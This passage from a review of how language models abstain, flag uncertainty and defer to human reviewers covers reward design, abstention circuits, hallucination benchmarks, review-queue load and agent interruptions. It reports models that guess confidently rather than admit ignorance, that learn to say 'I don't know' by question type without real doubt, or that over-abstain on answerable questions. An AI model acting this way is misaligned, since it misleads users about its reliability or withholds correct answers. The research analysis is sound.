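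This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. The researchers trained those variants on only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and the results varied widely between training runs. The reward also had a flaw. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 points and a wrong one loses 0.6. At 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The gap between right and wrong is 1 point in both cases, and training compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question, so the threshold has no effect on what the model learns if it answers every time. The model has to abstain in some attempts before it can learn from the reward when to abstain.

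Exact matching also marked some correct answers as wrong. In a sample of 150 responses, a reviewer judged 40 of the supposed errors correct, though fixing those marks hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. For a developer with a few thousand marked answers and limited computing power, the selector looks like the better first choice. Training one took about 40 minutes, compared with about two hours for a reinforcement-learning run.

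### Abstention inside the network

Several groups have looked for the parts of a network that control whether it answers or abstains. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that one of the company's Claude models declines to answer by default. Internal features that favour a reply such as "I can't answer that" stay active unless features that respond to familiar names suppress them. A familiar name can do this even if the model lacks the fact in question, which is how the misfires mentioned earlier lead to made-up answers.

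Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

Δ = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts an abstention)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. Even so, Δ was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

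To find the responsible parts, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every feed-forward block and every attention head (a part that moves information between tokens). They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates open, and another pushed them all closed. A median of 5.2% of the parts had gates that resisted this push. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that earlier layers build up a preference for answering and that later layers counteract it too weakly.

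Other results in the paper make this account less certain. Strengthening the parts labelled as promoting abstention, even by a factor of 1,000, hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions that the models answered, so their weakness cannot be the whole problem. The labels are also indirect, because the gates respond to the difference between the two kinds of question. A part that lowers Δ only on unanswerable questions would stay open and count as promoting answers.

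The parts are still useful for detection. A small classifier that reads their activations was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the sign of Δ at deciding whether to answer or abstain, with 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. It was trained on questions that have no definite answer or come without the text needed to answer them, so it may not detect when the model lacks a fact, such as Brenda Johnston's birthplace.

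Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the model's activations instead of individual parts of the model. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of questions, as with the simplest truth probes. They made separate directions for ambiguous questions, invented names and harmful requests, each from 64 pairs.

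In Qwen3-4B, adding any of these directions in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no effect. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of abstention, so the three must have something in common. But adding a direction also made the model abstain on more of the questions it should have answered. Each direction controls how readily the model abstains, but does not by itself make it better at abstaining on the right questions.

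### How often current models abstain

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on questions they should not answer outright, such as questions about an unknown future or questions with a false premise. Nguyen and colleagues cite it among large tests in which even the leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, it is also one of several studies in which training on problems with checkable answers made models worse at abstaining, even when the uncertainty was explicit in their reasoning. This would be expected if the usual reward encourages guessing.

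Mohamadi and colleagues also gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Newer models differ greatly from one another. The company Artificial Analysis tests them on factual questions from business, law, health, science and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

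wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%, although only 24% of its replies are wrong.

In October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the rates for OpenAI's new models were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model can have high accuracy and still often guess on the remaining questions.

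A low rate does not show that a model knows much, either. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, the most of any model in October, but its net score was 46, which implies it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, with about 59% right and 5% wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted 4 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 would score −20.

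Net scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in the benchmark's first results, and that the best scored 13. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have improved by more than the rise in scores.

Part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for has also happened. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the firm's overall ranking. But GPT-6.2 Astra came second despite its high hallucination rate, so the incentive to abstain is still weak.

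### Reported doubt or a learned phrase

A model trained to abstain may have learned to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, or it may have learned to say it in response to certain kinds of questions. Either would raise its score on questions like those in its training.

The results of Reinforced Hesitation partly fit the first explanation, because the models abstained mostly where they would have made errors. But a model could learn to recognize hard puzzles by their form and abstain on all of them, without estimating its chance of solving each one. The λ = 10 model abstained on over 95% of the hard puzzles, almost as if they were a single category. The experiment by Luo and colleagues is clearer evidence that training can change the use of the phrase without reference to what the model knows, although the changes were mostly limited to the kinds of question the training targeted.

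The prompt can cause abstention in a similar way. In Moon's tests, the line about the reply format contained no information about the questions but made the models abstain far more often. Terven and colleagues trained one variant with a fixed penalty while varying the threshold in its prompts, so the threshold never affected the reward. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 still made the model answer 2.2 percentage points fewer questions, a drop about as large as in the variant whose penalty did follow it. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence follows its readiness to stand by its answer, which is another reason not to take its words as a measure of its knowledge.

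A developer can test whether a model has learned to abstain on questions it would get wrong by making it answer the questions on which it abstained. If it gets, say, 30% of them right, compared with 90% of those it chose to answer, its abstentions help predict its errors. The model might still be abstaining based only on the type of question, so the developer should make the same comparison within a single type, such as birthplaces of equally obscure people. If the gap disappears, the model has learned which questions look difficult rather than which ones it can't answer. The test also measures over-abstention, since the 30% are correct answers that users never saw.

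## Passing uncertain statements to a person

When a model is unsure, a person may know the answer or catch an error. The system can release the statement with a warning, such as a hedge, a highlight or a confidence label, and let the reader decide how much to rely on it. Or it can hold the statement in a review queue until someone approves, corrects or rejects it. A warning adds no delay, but it helps only if readers notice it and can judge or check the statement. A review queue also protects readers who would ignore a warning, but reviewers can check only so many statements.

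### The load on reviewers

Suppose a system writes 10,000 statements, of which 5% are wrong. Its detector flags 80% of the wrong statements and 10% of the right ones, and every flagged statement goes to a reviewer. The reviewers receive 1,350 statements, of which 400 are wrong and 950 are right. Only about 30% of the flagged statements are errors, because right statements outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in the system's output. The other 8,650 statements go out unreviewed, and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewers catch 70% of the flagged errors, they stop 280 and miss 120, so 220 wrong statements remain in total.

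The table shows how this changes when errors are rarer or reviewers have less time. In the last two rows, the reviewers have a third of the time they need. They either rush through all the flagged statements and catch perhaps 40% of the errors, or read a random third carefully and release the rest.

| Situation | Flags | Flags that are real errors | Errors caught | Wrong statements released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
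| 5% of statements wrong | 1,350 | 30% | 280 | 220 |
| 1% of statements wrong | 1,070 | 7% | 56 | 44 |
| 5% wrong, reviewers rush | 1,350 | 30% | 160 | 340 |
| 5% wrong, reviewers read a third | 1,350 | 30% | 93 | 407 |

When errors are rarer, reviewers read almost as many statements but catch far fewer errors. They read about five flagged statements for each error they catch when 5% of statements are wrong, and 19 when 1% are wrong. If they also wrongly reject 5% of the correct statements they read, they lose about 50 correct statements in either case. That loss is small compared with the 280 errors caught at the higher error rate, but almost as large as the 56 caught at the lower one. Reviewers who find an error in only one of every 19 flagged statements may also start approving them without reading closely.

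If there isn't enough time to read every flagged statement, the system could withhold the unread ones instead of releasing them. In the last row, that would reduce the wrong statements released from 407 to 140, but would also withhold about 630 right ones. Reading the most doubtful statements first would help in either case.

Reviewers who see only flagged statements would miss the 100 unflagged errors, even if they judged every statement they saw correctly. A developer can estimate how many such errors there are by adding a random sample of unflagged statements to the review queue. A sample of 500 would contain about six errors, enough for a rough estimate.

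### Learning to defer

A detector sends a statement to a person because the model is unsure. But the person may not know the answer either. Methods for learning to defer therefore compare the two, and refer a case only if the person is likely to do enough better than the model to justify the cost. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the rule in general form: asking an expert pays off when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. If a wrong answer loses k points, the model is right with probability p and the person with probability q, the system should refer the case when

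k(q − p) > fee

Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points and a review loses 1. The model has a 10% chance of being right about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, and a reviewer without access to records has a 12% chance. Referring the question saves an average of 0.2 points on wrong answers, which is less than the point lost to the review, so the system should abstain. On a question about a drug dose, the model has an 85% chance of being right and a pharmacist has a 98% chance. Referral now saves an average of 1.3 points, which is more than the review loses, so the system should refer the question even though the model is far more confident about the dose than about the birthplace.

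The developer therefore needs data on people's accuracy as well as the model's. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a well-known early system of this kind, CoDoC, for medical imaging in 2023. CoDoC left the imaging model unchanged and used past scans with known outcomes to learn at which of the model's confidence scores clinicians had been more accurate than the model. It then referred new scans with those scores to a clinician.

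Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply the idea to language models and add the effect of a busy queue. Their system receives an answer with a confidence level, such as the number of sampled answers that agree. It refers the answer if the expected loss from an error is greater than the full cost of a review, which includes the delay that one more case causes. If h is the model's accuracy at that confidence level, k the loss from a wrong answer and M the full cost of a review, the system refers the answer when

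h < 1 − M/k

Suppose an error loses 10 points and a review loses 2. When the queue is empty, the system refers every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If ten cases are waiting, reviewers clear one per round, and each round of waiting loses 0.3 points, the delay adds 3 points, ignoring later arrivals. The total penalty for a referral, M, rises to 5, and the threshold falls to 50%. A threshold fixed at 80% would still refer answers with a 50% to 80% chance of being right, even though the delay makes referring them worse than answering.

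The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it finds out whether an answer was right only when it refers that answer to a person. If the first few reviewed answers at some level happened to be right and the system assumed the rest were too, it would stop referring such answers and might never discover that many of them are wrong. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. In a run planned for 50,000 questions, ten right answers out of ten give an estimate of only 27%, and 100 out of 100 give 88%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would need 60 right answers in a row at one level before it released an answer there without review.

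Tests of the method used Qwen models on mathematics and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs when reviewers were slow, but made no difference when they finished each case before the next question arrived. The method assumes that reviewers are always right, so it doesn't account for whether a person would do better than the model on a given question. If reviewers missed 30% of errors, each referral would help less and the threshold should be lower.

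### How readers respond to warnings

A warning leaves the decision to readers, who are poor at judging from ordinary text which answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, the readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which the readers could not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

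The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the cases where this wording matched the model's confidence, the readers' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, the one they chose instead was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they had rejected. A warning can therefore help readers judge a model's answer without helping them find the right one, if they have no better source.

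A hedge helps readers more when they can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave eight yes-or-no medical questions to 404 people, who could use the internet. Some also saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges regardless of whether an answer was right.

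First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The table shows participants' accuracy separately for the system's right and wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
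| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |
| Answers from a system that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| First-person group: answers without one | 92% | 44% |
| General group: answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |
| General group: answers without one | 95% | 33% |

Even with a first-person hedge, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers. They did better on these questions when they saw no AI answer, probably because they searched for themselves. About 93% relied on their own internet search when they saw no AI answer, compared with 19% when they saw unhedged AI answers. The system was wrong half the time, much more often than a good chatbot, which makes AI answers look more harmful than they usually are. Still, seeing a draft answer can discourage reviewers from checking it. Developers should therefore measure how accurate reviewers are when they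 can see the draft, or have them answer before seeing it.

Small differences in wording greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". A developer who rewrites hedges for style could change how often readers rely on the answers.

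Labels placed next to an answer seem to have much less effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Most of those who saw a confidence indicator saw a label, a speech bubble or a percentage below the answer, and the rest saw a sentence about how far sources agreed. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The percentage indicator showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low, so readers who took it literally should have given much more different ratings. The effect did not differ significantly between forms of indicator. But these participants only rated a screenshot, while those in the study by Kim and colleagues had to answer a question and could check the answer.

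Part of the reason may be that people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US users. Nearly 95% said they checked chatbot answers at least sometimes, mostly by searching online or reading the sources provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

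General disclaimers are even weaker, because the same notice on every answer doesn't show which statements are doubtful. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study with 378 ratings, trust in AI advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high regardless of the disclaimer.

### Trust in unmarked statements

A system that marks doubtful statements may lead readers to trust the rest too much. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short passages within an answer, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats in every sample, because methods based on agreement between samples don't mark them. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly assumed that a "high confidence" label meant the system had already verified the answer.

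Some extra trust in unflagged statements is justified, since in the example of 10,000 statements, 98.8% of them are right, compared with 95% of all statements. The danger is that readers stop checking unflagged statements altogether. Suppose that, without flags, readers check 30% of all statements and spot every error they check. They make 3,000 checks and find 150 of the 500 errors. Even if flags lead them to check only flagged statements, they find more errors than before as long as they check over 37.5% of those, which takes about 500 checks.

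The experiments give mixed evidence on whether this happens. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants whose system sometimes hedged showed no sign of accepting more unhedged wrong answers than participants whose system never hedged. When the system gave an unhedged wrong answer, accuracy was 44% and 33% in the two groups whose system sometimes hedged, and 33% in the group whose system never did. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate statistical models.

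In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) got less encouraging results from marking uncertainty inside an answer. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or words shaded by their token probability. None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. With scores for each step, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%.

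Agreement may have increased because readers assumed unshaded words had been checked, but the experiment didn't test this. The scores also came from the model's own statements and token probabilities, which are often too confident. A better detector might have helped more, but the displays, which were meant to encourage checking, either reduced it or didn't increase it.

Highlighting can also lower trust in answers the system is confident about. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), an experiment with 4,927 US adults, found that colouring text by the system's confidence made people less willing to trust and share search answers, whether the confidence shown was high or low. Reference links raised trust, even when they were broken or invented. Highlighting may have had opposite effects in the two studies because Li and Aral measured trust in answers about topics such as gun control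 and inflation, while Villavicencio and colleagues measured agreement on medical questions. In both studies, highlighting failed to make readers more sceptical of errors than of correct statements. Developers should therefore test an interface on answers they know to be right or wrong, and measure separately how often readers accept unmarked errors.

### Answers that change from day to day

A reader can learn little from a single answer by an ordinary chatbot. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a project that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were consistency over time, factuality, transparency, timeliness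 and civic responsibility.

Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation connected with the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asks only once, on a day when the answer is wrong, cannot tell that it would be different the next day. A system could detect this by asking common questions daily and sending those with conflicting answers to a reviewer. This applies the agreement test described earlier to answers from different days.

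Full Fact also found errors that this test could miss. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A model may repeat such an error every day without seeming unsure. To catch it, a reviewer has to know that the rule has changed or differs in Scotland, so such topics may need regular review even when the detector flags nothing. The report covers only 22 questions, so it shows that these errors occur in widely used products but not how common they are in everyday use.

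### When an agent should interrupt

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching, using software and sending messages. It may act on an early mistake long before anyone sees the result. The user usually prefers not to be interrupted until the task is finished, so the system has to decide when a doubt justifies interrupting them.

An agent can have accurate confidence in each step and still misjudge the chance that the whole run is right. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, and the agent is 90% confident in each. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 35% of runs. If the errors always occur together, because one misunderstanding spoils every step, all ten are right in 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole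 run, and that the gap depends on how the errors are correlated.

In real runs with four models and up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all stages of the runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. For example, if an agent is 80% confident at both step 10 and step 40, and succeeds in 90% of the early cases and 70% of the late ones, its confidence matches its average success rate. A developer who checks only the average would set a threshold that interrupts too often early on and too rarely later.

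Checking more often also causes more false alarms. The detector in the reviewer example flags 10% of correct statements. If it checked every step of a 50-step run in which the agent made no mistakes, the agent would interrupt the user five times on average. If the false alarms are independent, 99.5% of such runs would have at least one. To keep that share below 10%, the detector could flag only about 0.2% of correct steps, and it would then miss many more errors.

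Lin and colleagues argue that the system should estimate what an interruption would change, which they call the intervention advantage, as well as how likely the run is to fail. This is the reasoning behind learning to defer, applied at one point within a task. Suppose an agent is booking a flight to San José and is unsure whether the user means the city in Costa Rica or San Jose in California. It has a 60% chance of being right if it carries on and a 99% chance if it asks. If a failed booking loses 100 points and an interruption loses 5, asking before payment reduces the expected loss from failure by 39 points, far more than the 5 lost by interrupting. After a non-refundable payment, the chance of failure is still 40%, but asking can no longer prevent it. An agent should therefore be most willing to interrupt just before a step that it can't undo.

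The doubt also has to reach the user intact. Agents often pass text to one another, and hedges can get lost when they do. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that hedged text became more assertive after AI systems had repeatedly passed it on, and that readers rated the result as more credible than the original. If the first agent reports that Brenda Johnston was "possibly" born in Portland, the last may report it as fact. It would be safer to store the confidence score separately from the text and pass both along, so that rewording cannot remove the score.
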